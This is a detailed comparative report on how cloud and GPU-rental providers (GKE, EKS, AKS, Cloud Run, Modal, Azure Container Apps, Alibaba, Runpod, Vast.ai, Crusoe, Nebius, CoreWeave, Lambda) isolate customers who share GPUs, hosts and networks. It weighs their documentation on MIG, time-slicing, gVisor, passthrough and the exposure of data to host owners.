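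AWS bases its "cannot affect" claim on each MIG instance having its own memory, compute units and bandwidth. This separation is a good reason to expect protection from a busy neighbour, but it doesn't cover the driver, which all the containers on a node share. Google Cloud's main reason for caution is that a flaw in the driver could let a Pod on a MIG instance take over the host's kernel. A sandbox does not remove this risk, because the sandboxed program still has to reach the driver. Google Cloud also considers side-channel leaks between MIG instances possible.

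For untrusted workloads, Google Cloud recommends giving each Pod a dedicated node with its own GPUs, so that a break-in stays within one VM. An EKS customer could infer the same advice from AWS's general guidance on tenants, which suggests separate nodes where users need stronger isolation. But AWS does not make that recommendation for GPUs, and its MIG pages on their own suggest that a partition is enough.

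Kubernetes reserves nodes for each user with taints, marks on a node that block any Pod without a matching "toleration". Google Cloud points out that a malicious user who can write Pod specifications can add the toleration. AWS recommends policy software that modifies each incoming Pod so that it is scheduled on its owner's nodes. That software usually has three seconds or less to respond. If it takes longer, Kubernetes may admit the Pod unchanged, depending on the configuration.

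Microsoft describes MIG on AKS as "production-grade isolation" and manages it for the customer, including the driver. It also allows time-slicing and MPS, but customers must set these up themselves. Microsoft advises against both for production work with strict service-level agreements. This advice concerns speed and reliability, and Microsoft does not mention untrusted users for any of the three modes.

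SageMaker HyperPod is AWS's managed service for clusters that train and run large models. AWS's *Using GPU partitions in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* covers only MIG and promises "predictable isolation" to administrators who want to use GPUs better "across their organization". This wording suggests that the users are colleagues, though AWS does not exclude others.

| Service | Time-slicing | MPS | MIG | Modes the provider warns against for untrusted users |
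|---|---|---|---|---|
| GKE | Separate addresses, no memory limit | Limits on memory and threads | Hardware isolation | All three |
| EKS | No memory or compute isolation | "Memory isolation" | Instances cannot affect each other | None |
| AKS | No hardware-level isolation | No strong isolation | Strong isolation | None |
| HyperPod | Not covered | Not covered | "Predictable isolation" | None |

Not every customer can choose MIG. AWS's cheaper g5, g6 and g6e machines do not support it, and AWS points users of those machines to time-slicing instead. Every machine type that AWS lists as supporting MIG has eight GPUs. A small company with a few users on an inexpensive GPU is therefore likely to end up with a sharing mode that, in Google Cloud's view, requires those users to trust each other.

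### Can programs take turns on a MIG instance?

The documentation also conflicts on whether a customer can combine MIG with time-slicing. AWS says that time-slicing "has no effect on MIG instances" and that customers should use MPS to share an instance. Google Cloud recommends the combination as a best practice, and its guide to time-sharing gives an example with seven instances and three containers on each, for 21 containers on one GPU. NVIDIA agrees with Google Cloud, and one of its sample configurations lets seven containers share a single large instance.

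Two pieces of software make GPUs available to containers. NVIDIA's older device plugin lists the same GPU or MIG instance several times so that Kubernetes can assign it to several containers. The newer driver uses dynamic resource allocation (DRA), in which Pods share a GPU by naming the same claim. On a whole GPU, the customer can use the driver's "TimeSlicing" setting to choose how long each turn lasts.

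AWS's sentence closely matches one about this setting in Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)*, part of the DRA driver's documentation. Elsewhere, Kubernetes notes that the driver accepts the setting on a MIG instance without an error but that nothing changes in the hardware. Kubernetes' *GPU allocation* explains that MIG instances support time-slicing but not configuration of the interval. Most likely, then, only the choice of turn length has no effect, and programs on the same instance still take turns.

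AWS is therefore wrong to add that a MIG instance "cannot be further shared through time-slicing". A reader could infer that a container on a MIG instance has the instance to itself, when it may have co-tenants separated from it only by time-slicing or MPS.

### When the request hides the mode

People who run programs on a shared cluster often did not choose its sharing mode and may have no reason to suspect that one is in use. With the device plugin on EKS, the administrator can expose MIG instances under a "mixed" or a "single" strategy. Under "mixed", a Pod has to request a particular slice by name, such as mig-1g.10gb. Under "single", all GPUs on the node have the same layout, and a Pod requests one GPU just as it would request a dedicated one. AWS presents this as a convenience because existing configuration files keep working. In its example, a machine with eight A100 GPUs appears in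 Kubernetes as having 24 GPUs, each with 10 GB of memory instead of 40.

Time-slicing can be just as hard to notice. NVIDIA has an option that adds ".shared" to the resource name, but it is off by default, and AWS leaves it off in its examples. Four Pods can then each request one GPU and take turns on the same chip. The Bottlerocket documentation's example uses the longer name, so instructions for the same operating system differ on whether users see the word "shared". With the option off, NVIDIA's software adds "-SHARED" to a label on the node, which only users who can read node labels will see.

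GKE makes the choice more visible to whoever writes the Pod specification. They again request one GPU, but Google Cloud has them name the partition size or sharing strategy next to the request. Sharing through the DRA driver is also explicit. According to AWS, Pods share a GPU only if they name the same claim, and they must belong to the same namespace, a named subdivision of the cluster. If a customer gives each of its users a separate namespace, this method cannot put two users on one chip by accident. Time-slicing through the driver is still an early-stage feature and is off by default.

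The user can also check how the GPU is shared from inside the container, but this works better for MIG. In AWS's examples, NVIDIA's command-line tool lists the MIG instance and its size, but under time-slicing it shows only an ordinary L4 and its identifier, as it would for a whole GPU. AWS confirms time-slicing by checking that the identifier is the same in several Pods, which an administrator can do but a user with a single Pod cannot.

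## Serverless GPU containers: a whole GPU on a shared machine

Unlike Kubernetes customers, serverless GPU customers can't decide who else runs on their machine, because they supply only a container and the provider chooses the machine. The main services give each container at least one whole GPU, so customers rarely share a GPU at the same time. They are more likely to share a host, or to get a GPU that another customer used earlier in the day.

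### The path of one request

According to Google Cloud's *Security design overview*, a request to Cloud Run, the company's serverless container service, first reaches a front end that decrypts it and forwards it over a new encrypted channel. A proxy then sends it to an instance, which is a running copy of the customer's container. A scheduler chooses the "app server" that hosts each instance. Google describes app servers as multi-tenant, and each one creates and manages the sandboxes in which instances run.

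A Cloud Run instance with a GPU starts in about five seconds, with the driver already installed, according to Google Cloud's *GPU support for services* (version of 10 November 2026). The container then loads the model's weights and answers the request. When requests stop, Cloud Run can shut down every instance, which providers call scaling to zero. Google can then give the GPU to another customer.

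Other services follow broadly the same steps, and a different boundary applies at each one.

| Step | What customers may share | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The request arrives | Front end and proxies | Encryption as far as the front end, then the provider's own software |
| The scheduler picks a host | Processor, main memory, host software | A hypervisor, a sandbox or both |
| The provider attaches a GPU | The host's GPU driver, or the links between GPUs | Depends on how the GPU reaches the container |
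| The work runs | Nothing on the chip, if the GPU is whole | No partition needed |
| The service scales to zero | The same GPU, one after another | Whatever the provider does to clear it |

Providers write most about the second step, setting up the sandbox, and much less about the third, attaching the GPU, even though that can weaken the sandbox.

### Cloud Run's boundary around each instance

Google Cloud promises that a virtual machine monitor, the part of a hypervisor that runs a single VM, separates each Cloud Run instance from all others. It also enforces a boundary between containers within an instance, which it concedes is "not as strong". An instance holds several containers only when one customer deploys helper programs, known as sidecars, alongside the main one. The weaker boundary therefore does not separate customers from each other, and it matters mainly to customers who run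 someone else's code in a sidecar.

Cloud Run's first-generation sandbox uses gVisor, which intercepts a program's requests to the operating system, and its second-generation sandbox uses a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Google Cloud says both combine a software layer with a hardware-backed layer "equivalent to individual VMs", so a first-generation container does not depend on gVisor alone.

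Cloud Run chooses between the two execution environments unless the customer specifies one, according to Google Cloud's *Select an execution environment for services*. Google Cloud does not document which one a GPU service gets by default.

The security overview does not mention GPUs, and the GPU documentation does not mention isolation. Google Cloud's promise about "each" instance should include instances with a GPU, since it lists no exception. But the two layers it describes protect the processor and the kernel, and a GPU needs a further opening in the sandbox. Google Cloud does not disclose how it provides that opening. It could pass the whole device to the customer's VM, which would then run its own driver, or forward the container's driver calls to one driver on the host that serves several customers. Google Cloud installs the driver and places its libraries in the container, which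 would fit either design.

Cloud Run did not offer fractional GPUs as of 10 November 2026. The GPU count can only be set to one, and the customer gets a whole L4 or a whole RTX PRO 6000. Google Cloud does measure quota for the RTX PRO 6000 in thousandths of a GPU, or "milliGPUs", and gives new projects 3,000, equal to three chips. That unit would suit smaller sizes, and Google Cloud already sells eighths of the same chip as virtual machines. If it offers them on Cloud Run, having "a GPU" there would no longer mean having the chip to oneself.

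### How gVisor forwards GPU calls

A program in an ordinary container sends its system calls, such as a request to open a file, straight to the host's kernel. In gVisor, an open-source project that Google started, a process called the Sentry handles those calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own calls to the host. gVisor's developers call it an "application kernel" and distinguish it from both a hypervisor and a filter. If an attacker takes over the Sentry, a separate filter still blocks most system calls to the host's kernel.

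gVisor can't replace NVIDIA's driver in the same way. Its GPU component, nvproxy, passes driver calls through to the real driver on the host. As gVisor's *GPU Support* explains, a call takes the following route:

1. The program sends a command to the GPU driver with an ioctl, a general-purpose system call for controlling devices.
2. The Sentry receives it. If nvproxy does not support that command for the installed driver version, the call fails.
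3. The Sentry copies the command's parameters from the program's memory into its own. Some contain memory addresses or references to open files, which nvproxy translates so that they make sense outside the sandbox.
4. The Sentry makes the same call to the driver on the host, which carries it out.

nvproxy reproduces none of the driver's own logic, and its developers describe the overhead as negligible.

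gVisor filters whole commands. Its developers ran many GPU programs in the sandbox and supported the commands those programs used. gVisor exposes only three kinds of NVIDIA device file and by default allows only the driver features for computing and basic utilities, so an operator has to turn on graphics and video. An attacker in the sandbox cannot reach a flaw in a command that gVisor blocks. gVisor also continues to protect against general Linux flaws. For example, its developers write that it still blocks CVE-2022-0185, a kernel vulnerability, because the Sentry handles the system calls that the attack needs.

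nvproxy does not inspect what an allowed command asks the GPU to do. The developers specify that there is no validation of DMA buffers, the areas of memory that the GPU reads and writes directly. If the flaw is in a permitted command, the attack goes through to the driver. They also write that gVisor adds no hardware-level isolation beyond what NVIDIA's driver configures. Perot (2023), in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, had already given the same warning when GPU support was new: the driver and the hardware enforce isolation on the GPU, and gVisor does not.

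For a tenant with valuable weights, the GPU driver is the weak point. Google Cloud warns GKE customers that a flaw in the driver could let an attacker take over the host even from inside a sandbox. gVisor reduces the number of commands an attacker can try but leaves the shared driver in place.

The developers therefore call prompt driver updates "imperative". gVisor can delay these updates because each release supports only certain exact driver versions. An operator can force gVisor to accept another version, but the developers do not support this.

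### Modal

Modal is a serverless computing company whose customers attach GPUs to functions in their code. When a customer requests an H100 for a function, each of the function's containers gets a whole H100. A container can also have several GPUs.

In June 2026, Modal wrote that its compute jobs were "containerized and virtualized using gVisor". By 27 November, it had changed that description to a sandbox for each container "using primitives like gVisor or microVMs". A GPU customer who reads only the newer description cannot tell which of the two applies.

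Customers can run a Modal Sandbox, a product for code they do not trust, in a full virtual machine, but Modal's *VM Sandboxes* listed GPUs as unsupported in September 2026. In November, Modal's marketing article *Best GPU-Enabled Sandboxes for AI Agents in 2026* stated that GPU Sandboxes use the gVisor runtime. It is fairly safe to infer that Modal's ordinary functions and model servers also use gVisor, since the June wording covered all compute jobs and Modal has documented virtual machines only for Sandboxes without GPUs.

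Modal does not own most of the machines involved. It rents well over 20,000 GPUs at a time from AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (Belotti and Chang, 2025, *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy*). Some hosts are virtual machines and others are bare metal, meaning physical machines without the cloud company's hypervisor. Where there is a hypervisor, it separates Modal from the cloud company's other customers but does not separate two Modal customers on the same rented machine.

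When a host starts, Modal tests one GPU chosen at random from numbers 0 to 7, which implies that each machine has eight. A container that requests one GPU leaves seven for others. Modal does not disclose whether other customers can use those seven, but it has a strong commercial reason to fill the machine. If customers do share a machine, gVisor is probably the only software boundary between a customer and a hostile neighbour, with no hardware-backed layer like the one Google Cloud adds on Cloud Run.

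How quickly Modal updates its driver therefore matters. Belotti and Chang reported that Modal's machines ran version 580.95.05, NVIDIA's latest production driver at the time. Modal commits to fixing critical vulnerabilities in its systems within 24 hours of a fix becoming available and high-severity ones within a week, taking into account its own assessment of the impact. It also continuously runs test applications that check isolation. These can catch a misconfigured sandbox but are unlikely to find an unknown driver flaw.

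Much of Modal's capacity consists of rentals shorter than 24 hours. An attacker who took over such a host would lose it within a day, but could copy a model's weights in far less time.

Some data also leaves the sandbox by design. Modal stores encrypted function inputs and outputs for up to seven days, but its model servers and endpoints do not store requests or responses. An early-stage feature saves a snapshot of the GPU's state so that a function can restart faster. Any model weights in GPU memory at that point are presumably saved too, and Modal keeps function snapshots for 30 days. It tells customers not to use memory snapshots for protected health information.

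### MicroVMs with GPUs, and Fly.io's attempt

If a microVM had its own GPU, the driver would run inside the customer's VM instead of being shared, and an attacker who exploited a flaw in it would gain control only of their own VM. Yet many services that use microVMs do not offer GPUs. According to Northflank, which sells GPU sandboxes itself, neither E2B nor Vercel Sandbox supports them, and both run on Firecracker, a small open-source hypervisor that AWS developed.

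Fly.io is a cloud company that runs containers in fast-starting VMs on its own hardware. In *We Were Wrong About GPUs*, it explained that it normally used Firecracker but switched to Intel's Cloud Hypervisor for GPUs because Cloud Hypervisor could pass a physical device through to a VM. Getting a whole GPU to work this way took considerable effort, and Fly.io could not get a fraction of one to work.

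NVIDIA had recommended a standard Kubernetes cluster, on which Fly.io's customers would have shared a Linux kernel. The alternative was a conventional hypervisor. NVIDIA suggested VMware, and Fly.io thought QEMU, an open-source machine emulator, would have worked as well. But Fly.io wanted VMs that start in milliseconds, so its engineers spent months trying to make NVIDIA's host driver present virtual GPUs to Cloud Hypervisor. At one point they edited the closed-source driver's binary so that it would treat Cloud Hypervisor as QEMU.

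MIG did not help either. As far as Fly.io could tell, a MIG instance comes with an identifier for addressing the host's driver, but no separate device that a hypervisor could pass to a VM. The obstacle seems to be software support, since NVIDIA's vGPU software can put a VM on a MIG instance and Azure appears to use it that way. NVIDIA did not cater to small hypervisors.

Security was a second problem. Fly.io called a GPU "just about the worst case hardware peripheral", because it runs whatever computation the customer chooses while reading and writing memory directly, often including other GPUs' memory. The company therefore kept GPU customers on servers separate from its other workloads. Those servers stood idle more often and cost more per customer. Fly.io also paid two outside firms, Atredis and Tetrel, for large security assessments.

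Fly.io's choice of passthrough has its own risks because it gives the tenant's VM direct control of the GPU, whereas gVisor tenants reach it only through the driver. The provider therefore has to guard against attacks from the GPU itself. *Shared-GPU Security Learnings from Fly.io* (Braun, 2025), a conference talk, covered several such attacks. A GPU might send data directly to another device in the server, bypassing the IOMMU that is meant to confine it. An attacker might alter firmware that stays on the card for the next customer, or could use NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, to move from one GPU to another. According to a summary of the talk, Fly.io found NVLink cables that data centre technicians had installed without authorisation.

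Passthrough is probably still the better choice against a hostile co-tenant, provided the operator handles these points. An attacker needs a flaw in the hardware or its configuration, and driver flaws, which NVIDIA patches regularly, no longer give access to the host. But customers can't see whether the operator has done so, so Fly.io's explanation of its design was valuable.

The service no longer exists. Fly.io concluded that most developers wanted to call a language model rather than rent a GPU, and *Getting Started with Fly GPUs* carried a notice that GPUs would be unavailable after 1 August. In *GPU migration*, a thread on Fly.io's forum about the 2026 shutdown, customers considered Modal, Cloud Run and RunPod, a GPU specialist. They discussed ease of use, but nobody asked how the alternatives isolate customers from one another.

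### Azure Container Apps

Azure Container Apps is Microsoft's counterpart to Cloud Run. According to Microsoft's *Using serverless GPUs in Azure Container Apps*, it offers the NVIDIA T4 and A100 but doesn't support fractional GPUs or more than one GPU per replica (a running copy of an app). Only one container in the app can use the GPU.

Microsoft promises that "your data never leaves the container boundary", and a November 2025 announcement described this as "strict data isolation within container boundaries". Microsoft presents both statements as a benefit for data governance. They describe where the customer's data stays, but not what stops another customer from getting in. Taken literally, they would even be discouraging, because a plain container is the weakest boundary named for any of these services. Microsoft's security guide for Container Apps covers identities, passwords and networks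 but not the separation of customers.

Microsoft has been much clearer about the underlying platform. The service's pay-per-use "Consumption" profile runs on an internal system called Legion, and Microsoft lists a boundary enforced by its Hyper-V hypervisor among Legion's design requirements. In a post about Azure Functions, which also uses Legion, Microsoft calls Hyper-V isolation a prerequisite for "hostile multi-tenant workloads", and it is the only one of these providers to use the word "hostile" about its own customers.

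Microsoft says serverless GPUs belong to the Consumption type of profile, so it is reasonable to infer a Hyper-V boundary. However, Legion runs VMs inside other VMs (nested virtualisation), so a GPU would have to pass through two layers to reach the customer. Microsoft has not explained whether this happens.

A serverless A100 replica in Azure Container Apps comes with up to 24 processor threads and 220 GB of main memory, the same size as the smallest A100 virtual machine that Container Apps sells on reserved capacity. If each replica takes up a whole VM, Azure's ordinary hypervisor already separates it from other customers. The matching sizes suggest that each replica takes up a whole VM, but they don't prove it.

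Microsoft has named Hyper-V as the isolation boundary for one GPU product, a version of Container Apps dynamic sessions. Dynamic sessions run untrusted code, each in its own Hyper-V sandbox, according to Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions overview*. Chai (2025) announced the GPU version, then in private preview, in *Unlocking new AI workloads in Azure Container Apps*. In that post, Chai described sessions as having Hyper-V isolation but ordinary serverless GPUs as having only "full data governance". Microsoft may use the same boundary for both, but customers can cite Microsoft's statement only for sessions.

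The one documented alternative for customers who want more separation is Microsoft's "Dedicated" profiles, which run in a pool of VMs reserved for one customer. They include A100s, though Microsoft lists only two regions for them and bills for each running VM. Neither kind of GPU profile supports confidential computing, because Microsoft's confidential sizes for Container Apps have no GPU.

### Slices by the second on Alibaba Cloud

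Unlike the others, Alibaba Cloud's serverless service, Function Compute, offers GPU sizes smaller than a whole chip. Alibaba Cloud advertises custom amounts of "vGPU" memory starting at 1 GB, on instances that scale to zero. Customers pay for the chosen size and the time used. A customer with 1 GB could share the chip with many other tenants at once, which services avoid when they give each container its own GPU.

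Whether Alibaba Cloud offers a whole GPU or a fraction of one depends on the GPU type. For a 16 GB type that performs like an NVIDIA T4, it supports only the full card. In September 2026, the example in Alibaba Cloud's *Create a GPU function* was 48 GB on an "Ada series" card. This is probably a whole card too, because NVIDIA's Ada cards have at most 48 GB. Customers therefore can't tell from the service's name whether they share the chip.

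Alibaba Cloud describes the slices by memory, share of computing power and price, without naming the sharing mode. The term "vGPU" does not identify the mode either, but it can be partly inferred from the slice size. MIG creates at most seven instances, so a 1 GB slice cannot be a separate MIG instance on a card with 16 GB or more. Tenants with the smallest slices must therefore share compute units in some form.

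Alibaba Cloud's *What is cGPU?* also describes a tool that would fit. It lets several containers share a GPU, and the operator can set each container's memory limit to the megabyte and its share of computing power as low as 2%. If Function Compute used cGPU, its tenants would be containers sharing one driver, and a 1 GB slice would offer weaker protection than an AWS or Azure slice, where each VM has its own driver. But Alibaba Cloud describes cGPU as a product for its virtual and bare-metal servers, and Function Compute may not use it. Both the mode and the boundary should count as undisclosed until Alibaba Cloud confirms them.

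### When the GPU goes to the next customer

Where the GPU driver runs determines what an attacker gains from a flaw in it, and providers disclose less about where it runs than about their sandboxes.

| Service | Boundary between customers | Where the GPU driver runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Run | Virtual machine monitor (stated) | Undisclosed |
| Modal | gVisor (stated for GPU Sandboxes, inferred for other GPU work) | On the host |
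| Azure Container Apps | Hyper-V (inferred) | Undisclosed |
| Alibaba Function Compute | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Fly.io, until August 2026 | Virtual machine (stated) | In the customer's VM |

Providers differ in how precisely they identify the GPU driver. Alibaba Cloud gives the full version number for Function Compute, 580.95.05, which a customer can compare with NVIDIA's security bulletins. Google Cloud publishes only "580.x.x", and Microsoft gives only the major version, 570 or 580, and writes that patch versions may change without notice. Google and Microsoft customers therefore cannot tell from the documentation whether a particular security fix is in place.

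The handover of a GPU between customers is also poorly documented. Google Cloud writes that ending a Cloud Run instance discards its state and that every new instance starts "from a clean slate". It does not mention GPU memory there, though a customer could easily assume it is covered. Google Cloud advises GKE customers to reboot or delete the VM between untrusted workloads, but Cloud Run customers have no VM to reboot, so only Google can clear the memory. It may well do so, but it has not published a commitment.

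Modal's and Microsoft's descriptions of their GPU services do not cover clearing either. Belotti and Chang discuss resetting GPUs only as a way to repair faulty ones. Modal considered this too complicated and replaces or reinstalls the whole host instead. Their article is about reliability, so it is weak evidence about what happens between two healthy containers.

A customer can reduce the number of handovers by keeping an instance running, but the GPU will still eventually go to another customer. Cloud Run lets customers set a minimum number of instances, and Google Cloud bills them at the full rate even when they are idle, which removes most of the saving from using a serverless GPU.

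## GPU specialists and marketplaces: containers, bare metal and other people's machines

Runpod, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Crusoe specialize in renting out GPUs, from a single GPU to large clusters. Vast.ai runs a marketplace where other people rent out their machines. These companies mostly rent whole GPUs, so customers rarely have to worry about sharing a chip with another tenant. They differ in how much of the surrounding machine the customer gets (a container, a virtual machine or the entire server) and in who owns that machine.

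### Runpod: a container on a shared host

Runpod's main product is the Pod, a container with one or more GPUs attached (not a Kubernetes Pod). *Keeping Data Secure*, Runpod's guide for customers with sensitive data (read in December 2026), describes the company's isolation more exactly than most providers describe theirs. Each Pod and each serverless worker runs in its own container. While a Pod runs, Runpod reserves its GPUs for that customer and does not interrupt it for someone else's work. The host machine typically has four to eight GPUs and can run other customers' Pods at the same time. Runpod calls this "container isolation on shared physical hardware rather than a dedicated server".

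A customer can work out from Runpod's guide that nobody else uses the chip while the Pod runs, that the boundary is a container, and that someone who rents one GPU on an eight-GPU machine may share the machine with up to seven other customers. Modal shields the host's kernel with gVisor, but Runpod's guide does not name any such layer. The guide's sentence about reserved GPUs mentions only Pods, though Serverless workers very likely get the same treatment.

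Runpod is less careful further down the same guide. It calls its container isolation "sandboxing", a word that usually implies stronger isolation than a plain container provides, and tells customers they needn't worry about other people's code interfering with theirs. In the FAQ, it answers "No" when asked whether other users can access a customer's data or GPUs. That is fair as long as nobody has found a way out of a container, but a customer who reads only the FAQ could easily take it as a guarantee against attackers.

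### What "Secure Cloud" refers to

Runpod sells much of its capacity under the name Secure Cloud. On its page for large customers, *Ship AI products. Not infrastructure*, it writes that workloads are "isolated from other tenants through Secure Cloud and private pools". A reader would reasonably conclude that Secure Cloud puts a stronger boundary between customers.

According to the guide, however, the name "Secure Cloud" describes where the hardware sits, in Tier 3 and Tier 4 data centres run by vetted partners. The tiers are based mainly on how well a building's power and cooling survive a failure. Vetting the operator and the building reduces the risk of theft or of a dishonest technician, but a Secure Cloud Pod is still a container on a machine that other customers may be using.

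Runpod's "private pools" might improve isolation if the term means machines that only one customer uses, but Runpod does not define it on that page. It promises capacity "reserved for your organization", but mostly to ensure that GPUs are available. Runpod also advertises that a customer can move from self-service to an enterprise contract with its containers "untouched", which suggests that the isolation boundary stays the same by default. A large customer should therefore ask whether a private pool rules out co-tenants on the host.

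Runpod's statements about who controls the hardware also differ. Runpod writes in the FAQ that Secure Cloud Pods run on "Runpod-controlled hardware", but earlier in the guide that partners run the data centres. The earlier passage seems more reliable, since Runpod also tells customers there that they don't get physical custody of the machine. Elsewhere, Runpod warns that compliance coverage can vary by provider and region.

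### The host owner

Unlike an ordinary cloud, a marketplace involves host owners, the people or companies that own the machines and rent them out through the platform. A host owner has physical access to the machine and administrator rights on it, while the customer has an account only with the platform.

Container isolation mainly stops the program inside from reaching the rest of the machine, and does little to stop the machine's owner from looking inside. *Pod Security*, from Lium, another GPU marketplace, warns that a host that doesn't use confidential virtual machines can read every file in the container, the environment variables (where customers often put passwords) and the memory of running programs. The host can also observe unencrypted traffic and replace or modify the container. Lium describes this as a basic property of Linux containers, not a bug, and tells customers never to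 put the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets on such a machine.

Model weights are exposed to the machine's owner in the same way, because the weights file sits inside the container and passes through the machine's main memory on its way to the GPU. Encrypting the file before uploading it, as Runpod suggests for very sensitive data, protects the stored copy. But the program has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the key or the decrypted weights end up in memory that the owner can read. Renting a virtual machine instead of a container wouldn't solve this, since the owner would control the hypervisor.

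### Vast.ai and its hosts

Vast.ai's two articles on security do not include a list like Lium's. *Running Private AI Models Without the Risk of Data Exposure* (2025) says that several users may be running work on the same physical server and that containers limit each of them to their own data. *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* adds that the containers are "unprivileged", meaning that they run without special rights over the host. Both statements are about protection from other customers.

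On host owners, Vast.ai writes that they have "limited incentive to access client data". This is an argument about motives, and the company does not claim that owners are unable to read the data. It gives three reasons:

- A host needs time to build trust and earn verified status on the platform.
- Misusing data would damage the host's reputation.
- Finding and exploiting the valuable datasets costs money.

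The first two reasons only deter an owner who expects to get caught, and an owner who copies memory on their own machine leaves little for the customer to notice. The third is more convincing for miscellaneous files than for a language model, whose weights come in very large files with recognisable formats. Vast.ai also cites six years without a major incident, which is some reassurance, although undetected copying would not appear in that record.

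Vast.ai divides its hosts into two tiers. "Verified" hosts have passed a manual reliability test, but the label does not mean that anyone has checked the owner's honesty. Vast.ai recommends these hosts for general computing. The higher tier, also called Secure Cloud, is made up of data centre companies with at least an ISO 27001 security certificate. Vast.ai records their identity, ownership and source of funds, and they sign an additional data processing agreement.

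The higher tier makes it much less likely that the host owner is dishonest, and it gives Vast.ai a known company to pursue if something goes wrong. But it does not change what an owner could technically read, and Vast.ai describes the same container isolation for all hosts.

Customers also have trouble vetting a machine's owner themselves. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a research firm's comparison of GPU clouds, found that Vast.ai shows a data centre's ID number and country but not the name of the company behind it. Logging in to a rented machine put SemiAnalysis inside a container. Several Runpod customers told SemiAnalysis that Runpod discloses the region and a "secure" or "community" label, but not which hardware provider they will get.

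"Community" refers to Community Cloud, Runpod's own marketplace, for which it recruited outside hosts instead of buying hardware, according to Sacra's *RunPod's Asset-Light Marketplace Strategy*. Runpod has since stopped accepting new hosts. Plushcap's summary of *An update on the Community Cloud hosting application process*, a post on Runpod's blog, attributes the decision to the growth of Secure Cloud and demand for certified infrastructure, not to problems with existing hosts. Runpod's comparison of itself with Lambda still offered Community Cloud GPUs, so a customer who chooses the cheaper option may still rent from an outside host. A promise about Secure Cloud, such as Runpod's statement that it does not actively monitor workloads there, doesn't automatically extend to Community Cloud.

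### Virtual machines at Crusoe and Nebius

Crusoe and Nebius put a hypervisor between customers. *How Crusoe was the first to virtualize AMD’s Instinct™ MI 300x GPUs* (Carp, 2025) explains that Crusoe combines KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, with Cloud Hypervisor, which Fly.io had also used. Crusoe passes whole GPUs, local drives and InfiniBand cards (for fast networking between servers) through to the customer's VM, so the GPU driver runs inside the VM, not on the host.

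Crusoe's smallest GPU machines have one whole L40S or A100. Crusoe lists the one-GPU L40S machine with 8 processor threads and 147 GB of memory, exactly a tenth of what its ten-GPU machine has. Up to ten customers could therefore share one server, although Crusoe does not state this. Crusoe sells the H100 and newer NVIDIA chips only in groups of four or eight. A customer who rents eight H100s probably has all the GPUs in the server.

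Nebius advertises in *High-performance compute, cloud simplicity* that its virtual machines "don't virtualize GPUs and network interfaces". It presents this as a speed advantage, but the claim is also consistent with passthrough. Every GPU machine Nebius lists has at least one whole GPU. Its one-GPU H100 machine has an eighth of the processor threads and memory of the eight-GPU machine, so up to eight customers may share that server too.

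The H100s in Nebius' servers are connected by NVLink, and Red Hat's warning that operators must partition these links applies when different customers rent neighbouring chips. This problem mostly does not arise with Crusoe's line-up. Nebius' descriptions of its isolation cover its Ethernet and InfiniBand networks and its Kubernetes clusters, but not NVLink. The company may well partition the links, as any competent operator would, but a customer would have to ask whether it does.

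A customer who rents all eight GPUs in a Nebius server still gets a virtual machine. According to SemiAnalysis, Nebius runs customers' machines as VMs on a Kubernetes cluster that only Nebius can access. Nebius' *Security you can rely on* also promises that each customer's own Kubernetes cluster is isolated "at the virtual machine level". Few providers mention whether their own administrative software shares hosts with customers' VMs. Nebius disclosed in older documentation that some of its administrative software did, separated by the hypervisor and by physical processor cores, while the services most critical to security had their own hosts.

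### Whole servers at CoreWeave and Lambda

CoreWeave rents bare-metal servers through its Kubernetes service, without a hypervisor. It promises that "every node is single-tenant", which rules out co-tenants on both the host and the GPU. This is a much simpler promise than one about a partition, because it does not depend on the strength of any barrier inside the server.

The customer doesn't have the server entirely to itself, though. CoreWeave manages the operating system and hardware drivers, and by default it installs CrowdStrike, an intrusion-detection program, on its clusters. Such programs can help catch an attacker, but they normally need broad rights on the machine, so the customer has to trust both CoreWeave and CrowdStrike.

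Lambda sells three levels of separation. The clearest statement about its ordinary instances is in *Are "Public Cloud" instances resources shared?*, a Lambda forum thread where a staff member writes that the GPU is "dedicated to your instance for the duration of its lifecycle" but that the underlying cluster may have several tenants. The staff member does not specify whether those tenants can share a server.

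The middle level, 1-Click Clusters, mixes dedicated and shared parts, according to Lambda's *Security posture*. The GPU servers are single-tenant, including their memory, local drives and network cards. The management servers, which customers use to control the cluster, are virtual machines on hardware shared with other customers. They are reachable from the internet by default, and customers can log in to the GPU servers through them. An attacker who broke out of a neighbouring VM would therefore not reach the GPUs directly, but would be on the same hardware as a management server that connects to them.

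Lambda's top level is Superclusters, which it also calls Private Cloud. *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) describes them as having "no shared components from the perimeter firewall down", including switches, storage and management servers. For stricter separation, Lambda will build a locked cage around the cluster and let the customer control the door.

### Where the shared parts move

When customers no longer share a server, they may still share the equipment around it, and a hostile customer could attack that instead.

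**Network.** On a virtual machine, the hypervisor can enforce network rules where the customer cannot change them. On bare metal, a customer with administrator rights could switch off any rule in the server's operating system. Providers therefore enforce the rules on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. In what NVIDIA calls zero-trust mode, the DPU treats the server as untrusted. The server can use it as an ordinary network card but cannot reach its management side.

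CoreWeave relies on DPUs and on a separate virtual network for each customer. In July 2026, it wrote that each bare-metal node in its Kubernetes service included a BlueField-3, NVIDIA's DPU. But in a document last changed on 30 September, it claims only that DPUs separate infrastructure from the host "on supported Nodes". This wording may just be more cautious, but customers can't assume that every type of node has this protection.

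Clusters for training large models also need InfiniBand. Nebius runs several customers' clusters over the same physical InfiniBand network and gives each cluster its own partition key, according to its *InfiniBand™ networking for Compute virtual machines with GPUs*. The network's central manager assigns these keys, and NVIDIA says a server cannot choose its own partition. The keys control which machines can communicate but do not encrypt their traffic. Lambda goes further on its 1-Click Clusters by sending each customer's InfiniBand traffic only over physical links dedicated to that customer. Runpod promises "no routable path between tenants" on its multi-node clusters but does not say how it ensures this.

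Lambda's 1-Click Clusters keep files on a storage system shared by many customers. Each customer has its own portion, and Lambda encrypts the stored data. A company could therefore have its GPUs to itself while its model weights sit on shared equipment. On Private Cloud, only one customer uses the drives, and Lambda generates a unique encryption key for each cluster. Lambda does not encrypt data traveling between storage and servers there, arguing that the traffic never leaves the cluster's own hardware.

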